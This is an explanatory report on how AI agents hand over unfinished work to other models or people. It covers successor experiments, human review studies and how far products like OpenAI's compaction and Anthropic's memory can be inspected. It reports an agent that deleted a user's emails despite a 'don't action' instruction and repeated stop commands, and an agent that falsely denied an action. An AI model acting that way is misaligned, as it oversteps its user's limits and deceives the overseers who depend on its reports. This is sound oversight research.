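Three open models, Qwen3.6-27B itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2, served as successors in 2,172 takeovers in total. KC and Budathoki use "handoff debt" to mean the extra work a successor has to do because the handover is inadequate. They measured it mainly in steps, counting each action and each result as one step. The table shows the median number of steps, with the percentage of tasks solved in brackets.

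| Successor | Files only | Raw log | Free summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 (46.4%) | 41 (52.5%) | 53 (51.4%) | 55 (50.8%) |
| Gemma | 49 (42.5%) | 21 (49.2%) | 33 (44.2%) | 39 (43.6%) |
| Devstral | 175 (34.3%) | 73 (49.2%) | 123 (43.6%) | 125 (44.8%) |

Any record of the earlier work reduced the number of steps the successor took, by 20% to 59%, and the raw log reduced it the most. Although the log was long, it also cut the total text the successor had to process by 50% to 59%, because a successor that makes fewer calls rereads its history less often.

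The reductions look smaller when each run is compared with the files-only run from the same point. For Gemma with structured notes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 1% to 18%. But the overall result held when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the takeovers three times each, and when they used Gemma and Devstral as the first agent. The figures don't include the resources used to write the notes.

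### Fewer steps, but few more finished tasks

The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent, ranging from 1.1 to 14.9 percentage points. The raw log helped all three successors by more than chance would easily explain. The summaries and structured notes clearly helped only Devstral.

Some of these gains came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already solved the problem, although the successor didn't know that for certain. Devstral broke 14 of these solutions when it had only the files, and one when it had a summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks that Devstral solved with summaries.

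At another 110 points, the work was actually unfinished. Successors given only the files solved between 14% and 24% of these tasks, and the best result with any record was 28%. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with the files alone. All three successors are small models, and a current frontier model would presumably solve more. For these models, a good record mostly saved effort and seldom turned a failure into a success.

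### Why takeover after a failed test was hardest

Successors given only the files needed the most steps at the 31 points that followed a failed check, with a median of 122 for Qwen, 63 for Gemma and 191 for Devstral. They also solved the smallest share of tasks there. The files contain the first agent's latest change, but a successor can't tell from them what the agent tested, what failed, or whether the change was a considered fix or a guess.

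The raw log supplies this history. Devstral solved 12 of these 31 tasks with the log, up from 6, and Qwen solved 15, up from 11. Gemma went from 12 to 14 with the log but fell to 10 with a summary. These numbers are small, and the tasks may also have been harder to begin with, since the first agent had already failed a check on every one.

The refund agent's unexplained refusal of Mr Harkin's claim would leave the employee in a similar position.

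### The fields of the structured note

The program fills in half of the structured note from its own records:

- whether the project's files have changed
- which source files changed
- any other files the agent left behind
- the outcome of checks after the latest change
- the last command the agent used to check its work
- the evidence from that check
- a label for the state of the work, such as "needs completion"

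A model writes the other half from the log:

- its understanding of the problem
- the work completed
- the evidence observed
- failures and error messages
- what remains uncertain
- what may need to be undone
- the recommended next action

This division makes some errors less likely, because the program compiles the list of changed files and the model can't introduce mistakes into it. The uncertainty field also helps a person tell guesses from facts.

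However, none of the fields is for standing instructions. The experiment didn't need one because every successor received the full original task description. But the refund agent's manager gave the 200-dollar rule in a later message, so a note with these fields could omit it, as summaries often do. Adding a field for the rules still in force, and who set them, would fix this.

A note with fixed fields can also leave out details that don't fit them. On one bug in the testing tool pytest, Qwen succeeded with the raw log and with the summary but failed with the structured note, which didn't make clear whether the checks had passed. On a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, only the structured note led to a fix. That note recorded the bug, the relevant test and the first agent's doubts about its own partial solution. On another Sphinx bug, only the raw log led to a fix.

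KC and Budathoki also saw successors trust a note's interpretation too much and continue with an unproductive approach, even though every successor had instructions to treat the handover as historical evidence and check it against the files.

### Six models take over the same work

In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) compare two kinds of handoff record using HSC-Bench, their benchmark of 1,039 tasks. For each task, a successor received either the most recent part of the first agent's transcript, word for word, or a "structured state" with the same number of tokens. GPT-4.1 wrote the structured state, which organizes the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

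In 300 of the tasks, the successor had to name the lines of code relevant to a software problem that another agent had been investigating. Li and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1, penalizing both missing and superfluous lines. All six successors scored 0.11 to 0.16 higher with the structured state. GPT-5.4's score, for example, rose from 0.08 to 0.23.

Much of the difference came from files the first agent had looked at early on. When the first agent had already come across relevant files, the structured state preserved 93% of their locations on average, compared with 13% for the recent transcript.

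The other 739 tasks test whether a successor continues the work correctly. Li and colleagues built them around three situations: a conversation in which the user has changed some facts and left others unchanged, an order service where some operations are already complete, and a report on unfinished coding work. Each response had to meet 8 to 17 requirements. The table gives the average percentage of requirements met and the percentage of tasks in which the successor met every one.

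| Successor | Requirements met, recent transcript | Requirements met, structured state | Fully correct, recent transcript | Fully correct, structured state | Fully correct, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 41.1 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3 | 89.5 | 35.0 | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 86.7 | 89.8 | 36.7 | 47.2 | 51.6 |
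| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 78.0 | 85.8 | 30.7 | 42.9 | 53.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 42.2 |

Kimi K2 is the exception. With the structured state, which helped most successors, it met fewer requirements on average but got more tasks entirely right. Its scores rose by 6 points on the conversations and fell by 9 on the order service.

The gains in fully correct tasks also depend on what counts as correct. When Li and colleagues also required the successor to report an order's status correctly in a particular field, the structured state kept its advantage only for GPT-5.4. The other five models did worse with it than with the recent transcript, though for most of them the difference could be due to chance.

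### When the full history was not enough

Even with the complete history, the six successors failed at least one requirement in 42% to 58% of the tasks. The handover can't explain all of these failures, because GPT-5, which had done the earlier work, got only 53% of the tasks fully right when it continued from its own full history. GPT-5.4 reached 85% when Li and colleagues gave it the target facts directly, so some of the remaining failures must come from how the successor used the facts or filled in its answer.

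Successors sometimes repeated work that was clearly recorded as complete. In 19 of the order tasks, both kinds of record showed that the first agent had already updated the customer's address. Successors given the structured state repeated the update in 2 of 114 attempts, while those given the recent transcript never did. Repeating an address change is harmless, but repeating a refund costs money, so the employee would want the payment system to block a second payment regardless of what is in the notes.

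The two experiments gave different results for prose summaries. In HSC-Bench, GPT-5.4 did worse with a prose summary than with a recent transcript of the same length, and clearly worse than with the structured state. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, summaries and structured notes performed about equally well. Length limits may explain part of the difference, since they cut off 284 of the 739 summaries in HSC-Bench. The structured state's lead over prose shrank from 5.8 points to 3.0 on the conversation and order tasks with complete summaries.

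### How long a person would need to read the same records

A language model can read a long log in seconds, so the raw log's success with models may not carry over to people. KC and Budathoki report the median length of the successor's opening prompt for each kind of handover. The table converts these lengths into reading time, assuming six characters per word (including the space) and 250 words a minute, the speed used earlier for the full log.

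| Handover | Characters | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 7,200 | 1,200 | 5 minutes |
| Free summary | 9,800 | 1,630 | 7 minutes |
| Structured note | 10,000 | 1,670 | 7 minutes |
| Raw log | 87,000 | 14,500 | 58 minutes |

Every successor has to read the instructions and problem description in the files-only prompt. A note adds about two minutes of reading to that, and the raw log adds about 53 minutes. One in ten prompts with the raw log was at least 150,000 characters long, which would take at least 100 minutes to read, and the longest would take more than five hours. Some of the tasks were rated at under an hour, so a person could spend as long reading the log as solving the problem from scratch.

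Whether the log is worth reading depends on how much work it saves. It saved Qwen 12 to 14 more steps than the notes did. An action and its result count as two steps, so this is about six or seven actions, such as opening a file or running a test. A person would spend 51 more minutes reading the log than the note, so the log would save them time only if each avoided action took at least seven minutes. The log saved Devstral about 25 more actions than the notes did, so each would have to take only two minutes.

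This calculation is rough. People may read code and error messages more slowly than prose, but they also skip repetitive output and search for what they need. A person also might not need the same actions as a model. Still, the notes take so much less time to read that an employee should probably start with them and use the log to check particular points. This is possible only if someone has kept the log, and ideally the notes link to it, as they do in some memory systems.

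### People checking an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people notice an agent's mistakes. In its controlled study, 12 employees of a large technology company imagined returning to web research that an agent had finished while they were away. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a suggested limit of five minutes each.

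For four of the answers, they had the agent's ordinary record, a text log with screenshots. For the other four, they also had a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of assumptions the agent had made, and links from both to the relevant parts of the log. The researchers prepared these additions by hand.

With the ordinary record, participants took an average of 233 seconds per answer and judged 73% correctly. With the improved record, which included a checklist, they took 221 seconds and judged 77% correctly, a difference too small to mean much. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either record. But their confidence in those mistaken judgments rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale when they had the checklist. Its green check marks may have reassured them, even though the marks came from the agent's own account of its work.

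An earlier study in the same series suggests why people miss such errors. Twelve participants used the agent to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong result, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only half of the people affected noticed the estimate. In another study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

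The employee could make the same mistake with a tidy note on Mr Harkin's claim. "Compared the photograph with the listing, found a different model, refused" describes a sensible procedure, but the agent may have opened the wrong listing. The employee has to look at the photograph and the listing to find out.

### People looking for facts and decisions in a log

People find specific facts in a log more reliably. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each of two agent runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. With the agent's standard viewer, they took an average of 145 seconds per question and answered 80% correctly. With a redesigned viewer that separates different kinds of actions and shows a timeline, they averaged 90 seconds and answered 93% correctly.

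At those speeds, an employee could look up the refund agent's four example facts in six to ten minutes. But the participants had guidance on where to look and questions that told them what to look for. The employee has neither, and a three-week log would be much longer than these runs.

*Atlas* (2026) reports that decisions are harder to find than facts. In its interviews with 12 people who regularly use agents for research, all of them had trouble working out what an agent had chosen and why. They typically spent half an hour to three hours making sense of a run. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 items instead of 2,000.

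The researchers then had 14 other people each review two agent runs on topics they had chosen. Participants had a chat window with the agent's log for both runs, and for one they also had a diagram of the agent's decisions, including options it had postponed or rejected and the recorded reasons. The log contained the same options, but participants often missed them there. Their median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 3.8 with the log alone and 6.0 with the diagram. All 14 preferred the diagram for this purpose, but these results are opinions and don't test whether participants understood the decisions.

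A diagram of this kind would help with Mr Harkin's claim only if the agent had recorded its reason.

### What people have not yet been asked to do

None of these people had to finish an agent's work. The closest study, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), turned completed agent runs into editable diagrams. Twenty participants reviewed runs that contained errors and then did a related task. The diagrams helped them understand the runs and find errors, mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. On the related task, adapting the diagram worked about as well as adapting the original instructions. But the first task was already complete, so the study didn't test whether people could take over an unfinished one.

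Hospitals have more experience with handovers between people. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes how medical errors fell when hospitals introduced a standard format for shift changes. This is encouraging for structured notes, but people gave those handovers, and the format covered conversations as well as written reports. *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which AI-written handover summaries were slightly worse than doctors' own, with minor omissions but no major safety problems. The comparison covered the quality of the notes but not how well the next doctor cared for the patient.

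Bishop and colleagues' own experiment has a similar limit, because they calculated the benefits for a hypothetical successor and never observed a real one. They combined people's handover reports with automatic records of 13 partly completed tasks. They estimated that the combination would save a successor more searching than either source alone. It also contained much less false information than a report that a language model wrote directly from the same material.

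No study appears to have given people the same half-finished agent task with different records of the earlier work (files only, a raw log, a summary or a structured note) and measured how quickly and correctly they completed it. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) observed developers working with a coding agent, but they compared the agent with a less autonomous assistant and did not compare kinds of handover.

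Complete takeovers by people may also be rare while the agent is still running. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how developers used agents to help build a new AI model. The developers recalled a difficulty in 588 tasks, and a person took over the work in 0.7% of them. More often, people gave the agent missing information (35%) or diagnosed the problem and changed the method (35%). The retailer's employee can't help an agent that has stopped, but could give its notes to a new one and supervise. The experiments with model successors would then apply more directly, and the employee's main job would be to supply what the notes left out.

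## What people can inspect in deployed products

How much of the refund agent's memory the employee can open depends partly on whose product the retailer used to build it. Some companies let customers read, edit and export an agent's memory as ordinary text, while others return part of it in encrypted form. A proposal to extend the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software, describes similar differences in compaction. Some agents provide a readable summary, some provide only an encrypted result, and some report only that compaction has started or finished.

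The table shows what several products offer, with the date of the documentation in brackets.

| Product | What a customer can read | What a customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compaction endpoint (November 2026) | The user's messages, but not the encrypted item that replaces everything else | Nothing inside the encrypted item |
| Anthropic's compaction (May 2026) | The whole summary | The instructions for writing it |
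| Anthropic's memory stores (November 2026) | Every entry, and earlier versions for at least 30 days | Every entry |
| Memory files of OpenAI's coding agent Codex (May 2026) | All the files | The files, though OpenAI advises against relying on this |
| ChatGPT's memory (October 2026) | A summary that can leave out details, and some of the sources behind an answer | The summary, saved memories and original chats |

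### OpenAI's encrypted compaction item

Developers can compact a conversation by sending it to a separate OpenAI endpoint. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, as of November 25, 2026, the endpoint returns all the user's messages followed by a single compaction item. In the page's example, a user asks for a web page for a dog-petting café and the model writes one. After compaction, the user's request is still readable, but the model's reply has become part of a string that begins "gAAAAABpM0Yj". The compaction item replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning, according to earlier documentation that a developer quotes in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*.

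In the refund agent's case, the manager's 200-dollar rule would survive word for word if the manager sent it as a user message, whereas ordinary summaries often lose a user's standing rules. The employee would still have to find the rule among three weeks of messages. The promise to Mrs Dunne and the reason for refusing Mr Harkin came from the model, so if they survived at all, they would be inside the encrypted item.

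OpenAI can also compact a conversation automatically once it passes a length the developer sets. The developer may then drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small, according to OpenAI's compaction guide of November 18, 2026. If the retailer's program did that and kept no log, the employee would have no readable copy of the manager's rule either.

### Locked access and unreadable representations

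An employee who can't read an encrypted record lacks only access, because anyone with the key can recover the record exactly. Latent memory is different because even the owner of a memory vector needs a decoder to read it, and that decoder may not exist or may get details wrong.

OpenAI's compaction item is encrypted, and people might not be able to read it even if it were decrypted. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. OpenAI's guide calls it opaque and not meant for people to interpret, but elsewhere calls it a summary. These descriptions don't establish whether the decrypted item would be plain English, vectors or something else.

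The size of one encrypted item suggests that it held more than a short text. In *Compaction encrypted content too long 400 error*, the developer LoGic142 reported an item of 17.6 million characters. Writing encrypted data as text makes it about a third longer, so the item contained about 13 million bytes. The text of a full million-token context window would take up only four or five million bytes. The item may have included images, or a fault may have made it that large.

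According to Bolin, an OpenAI engineer, OpenAI's servers can decrypt the encrypted reasoning that a customer sends back from earlier in a conversation. For customers with zero data retention, he writes, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. He was describing reasoning, not compaction items, but both use the same kind of encrypted field, so the arrangement is probably the same. The retailer would then have the encrypted record and OpenAI the key. If the retailer lost the record, OpenAI would have no copy.

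Zero data retention is also the main reason OpenAI gives for this design. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers not to keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, so the customer has to carry the agent's state from one request to the next. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green gives a similar explanation for why AI companies send customers hidden reasoning at all.

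Although this explains why the customer stores the record, it doesn't explain why the customer can't read it. Anthropic's compaction is also available with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*, yet it returns a readable summary. Another likely reason customers can't read OpenAI's item is that it carries forward the model's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show them in full.

Other parts of OpenAI's products have also become harder to read. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, Codex began encrypting the instructions that a main agent gives its helper agents in early June 2026. OpenAI gave no reason. Some developers suspect it wants to stop competitors from training models on these instructions, but The Decoder considers data retention an equally plausible reason.

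Like OpenAI, xAI compacts history into a form that customers can't read, according to a copy of xAI's documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) published in June. Customers can store the encrypted result in their own database, but it is meaningful only when they send it back to xAI.

An encrypted record can also become unusable. OpenAI's service rejected an item it had produced for LoGic142 because the item exceeded the limit of about 10.5 million characters. The Decoder reports that some handoffs between Codex agents failed because the receiving side couldn't decrypt the instructions, sometimes even when both agents used the same model. The retailer can protect itself by having its program log the messages and tool results before compaction, while they are still readable.

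### When Codex writes a plain text summary

Codex's code is public, so people can check how it uses the compaction endpoint. Bolin writes that in an early version, the user typed a command, the model wrote a summary, and Codex continued from that summary. By January 2026, Codex was calling the endpoint automatically when a conversation passed a set length.

The older method was still in the code in March. *Codex Compression (Compaction)*, by the GitHub user sam-saffron-jarvis (2026), found that Codex chose between the methods by checking which company provided the model. If the provider was OpenAI, Codex used the endpoint and left its own text summary field empty. For any other provider, it used the older method, which worked as follows.

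1. Codex adds an instruction to the history, asking for a handoff summary for another model. The summary should cover progress, key decisions, constraints, the user's preferences, remaining steps and critical data.
2. The model writes the summary as an ordinary reply.
3. Codex collects the user's most recent messages, up to a total of 20,000 tokens.
4. It replaces the history with those messages and the summary.

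This would help the employee with the promise to Mrs Dunne, since a readable summary might include it. But if the messages after the first week came to more than 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, the new history would omit the manager's original message, and the rule would survive only if the summary repeated it. The encrypted route is therefore safer for preserving what the user wrote, although the plain text route makes it easier to inspect what the agent did.

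*Codex CLI Context Management Research*, a second analysis of the code, found the same check. But in the forum thread *Codex macos app*, a user running OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service reported an error from the remote method, so using another provider may not guarantee a readable summary.

### The files that Codex keeps on the user's computer

Codex also saves session files on the user's computer. According to *OpenAI Codex Memory* (2026), a blog post by MemNexus, which sells a memory product, these files contain the full transcript of each session. An employee who found them could read the messages and tool results even if the model now receives an encrypted item. Since the June change, though, some of the instructions to helper agents appear in the session history only as unreadable strings.

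Codex can also build memory files from earlier sessions. OpenAI's *Memories* (copy from May 26, 2026) describes this as an optional feature that saves users from repeating the same background. The files contain summaries, lasting entries, recent inputs and supporting evidence. People can inspect them, but OpenAI advises against relying on manual edits because Codex generates the files.

Codex waits until a session has been idle for a while before it extracts memories, to avoid summarizing unfinished work. If a computer fails in the middle of a job, the memory files may therefore lack the most recent work, which a successor taking over the job needs most. OpenAI tells teams to put rules that must always apply in a separate instructions file or in the project's documentation, rather than rely on memory. A retailer that followed this advice would have the 200-dollar rule in a document that people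 had written and could check.

### Anthropic's readable summaries

In Anthropic's compaction, the model Claude writes a text summary on Anthropic's servers, and the customer receives it. In the default instructions in *Compaction*, as of May 30, 2026, Claude is told to include anything that would help the work continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The instructions don't specifically mention a user's rules or the promises an agent has made.

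A developer can replace these instructions. In the experiments described earlier, summaries were more likely to keep lasting constraints when the instructions explicitly asked for them, so the retailer could ask for every rule, promise and refusal, with reasons. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, as of November 26, 2026, developers can also keep recent messages word for word or use their own summarizer. None of these options makes a summary complete, as the earlier test with 15,000 web addresses showed.

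### Anthropic's memory stores

Anthropic offers memory stores, which are collections of text documents, for information that should outlast one session. The agent sees a store as a folder and works with it using ordinary file tools. People can read, edit and export the documents through a web console or their own programs, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory* (as of November 20, 2026).

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives two reasons for this design. The company found that agents use memory most effectively when it builds on tools they already use. Developers can also export and manage the files, which gives them control over what an agent retains.

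The change log could help the employee as much as the documents do. Every edit creates a new version that no one can alter, and the log records which agent and session made the edit. If the agent had overwritten the 200-dollar rule with the exception for recalled kettles, the employee could find the rule in the earlier version. To restore the old text, the employee would copy it back into the document.

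Anthropic keeps each version in the history for at least 30 days after the agent writes it, and keeps recent versions longer if the document still exists. If the refund agent wrote a note on its first day and deleted it the next, the employee who arrives three weeks later has about nine days to find and export it.

The retailer can also attach a store that the agent can read but not change, which would be a good place for the manager's rules. The session record shows when the agent read or wrote a document, so the employee could check whether the agent had read the rule before it paid for the 400-dollar sofa, but not whether the rule affected its decision.

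This access reduces privacy. Unless the customer hosts the agent, the service isn't eligible for zero data retention, and Anthropic keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. The log also records what the agent wrote without any check for accuracy, so if the agent misunderstood an email, the store will contain the mistake.

### ChatGPT's memory summary

ChatGPT, which people use mainly for conversation rather than unattended jobs, has moved away from a plain list of memories. The original system saved individual entries, often because a user had asked it to. OpenAI wrote in its 2026 announcement *Dreaming* that these entries tended to go out of date and missed things users hadn't asked it to save. The new system runs in the background, reads across many conversations and maintains a combined account of the user. OpenAI says it needed a method that could serve hundreds of millions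 of people over several years.

Users see this memory through a summary page. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (copy from October 27, 2026) describes the page as a high-level view that may not include everything ChatGPT can draw on. It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or based on sources that ChatGPT doesn't list individually. A fact's absence from the page is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT doesn't have it. ChatGPT may also list the sources behind an answer, such as an old chat or an email, but OpenAI warns that this list can be incomplete.

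Users can type a correction or mark part of the summary. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", but this leaves the source in place. To remove a fact fully, they have to delete it everywhere it appears, including saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps. Where available, users can switch back to the older list of entries, which is easier to check item by item.

The new system also rewrites memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a plan to visit Singapore in July becomes a record that the user went there in July 2026. This is useful for travel tips but could be risky for unfinished work. If a similar system changed "Mrs Dunne will get a call on Friday" to "Mrs Dunne got a call on Friday" just because Friday had passed, the employee would think someone had made the call, even if no one had.

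### Access is not accuracy

OpenAI tested the new memory by checking whether ChatGPT's answers used the right facts, followed the user's preferences and stayed current. Those tests don't show whether the summary page matches what the system remembers. Anthropic's evidence is also about performance. Its announcement quotes Rakuten, whose agents made 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory, but this figure doesn't measure whether the agents' notes were accurate.

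The HaluMem results for Mem0 and Supermemory, described earlier, are a reason to be cautious about commercial memory products. Researchers could audit ChatGPT in a similar way by introducing known facts over many chats, recording which ones appear on the summary page, and then asking about the rest. The facts that ChatGPT recalls but the page omits would show how much a person misses by reading only the page.

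### The emails that Summer Yue's agent deleted

An incident in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to find out what an agent forgot. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. According to Fortune (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to".

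The agent started deleting Yue's emails anyway. The programmer Simon Willison published her account with a description of her screenshots. At 6:01 p.m. she told the agent "Do not do that", and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It kept running commands, one of which carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Fortune reported that she lost her entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reported that hundreds of emails were affected, some of them archived rather than deleted.

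Yue observed the instruction, the deletions and the ignored messages, though the account comes from her own posts. She inferred the cause, writing that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. This explanation fits the weeks of success with a smaller inbox. The later inbox experiment modeled on the incident shows that compaction can cause such deletions, but it doesn't prove that compaction caused these.

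Yue was less certain in a later post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had beforehand deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's text files, but she thought she might have missed one and hadn't yet worked that out. CoClaw, a community website, notes that the documents it reviewed don't independently confirm that compaction was the cause. The best evidence would be the full history before compaction and the shortened version after it.

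Losing the first instruction also can't fully explain why the agent ignored the later ones, which arrived while it was deleting. The program may have been in the middle of a long command and not yet passed her messages to the model, but that is a guess. An employee taking over who blamed compaction without checking further might restore the missing rule and restart an agent that still couldn't be stopped.

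### Asking the agent what it remembers

If part of the memory is encrypted, the employee can send it back to the model and ask what it contains. OpenAI likewise tells ChatGPT users to ask the model if they want more detail than the summary page gives. In the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, one developer asked the model about information that was now only in an encrypted item and reported that the answer was completely accurate. This was a single informal test, but it shows that the model can recover at least some facts from a record that people can't read.

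Unlike searching a log, asking doesn't require the employee to know Mrs Dunne's name. The employee can ask, "What have we promised customers, and by when?" The employee could also send the saved record separately with each question, so that one answer doesn't influence the next.

However, this works only while the agent's model and account are available. For an encrypted item, the employee needs the item itself, access to OpenAI's service and a model that can still use the item. If the agent stopped because the retailer's account was closed or the service was down, the employee may have no model to ask.

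The employee should also ensure the agent can't act while it answers. According to OpenAI's guide, automatic compaction preserves descriptions of tools that a developer added during the conversation, and the model can request those tools again as soon as it resumes. The retailer's own program carries out these requests, so it is safest to ask through a separate program that isn't connected to payments or email.

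An agent's answers need checking against another source. A model can fill a gap with a likely guess, and in October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done. Even an honest answer may explain little. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* describes screenshots in which Yue's agent admitted breaking her instruction. The deletions already showed that, and the admission doesn't establish why it happened.

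The employee can check what the agent says about order 4471 in the sales system, ask the manager about the refund limit, and ask Mrs Dunne about the promised call. The reason for refusing Mr Harkin is harder to check. If the model never wrote it down, it may produce a plausible reason based on the refusal, so the employee should treat that answer only as a suggestion.
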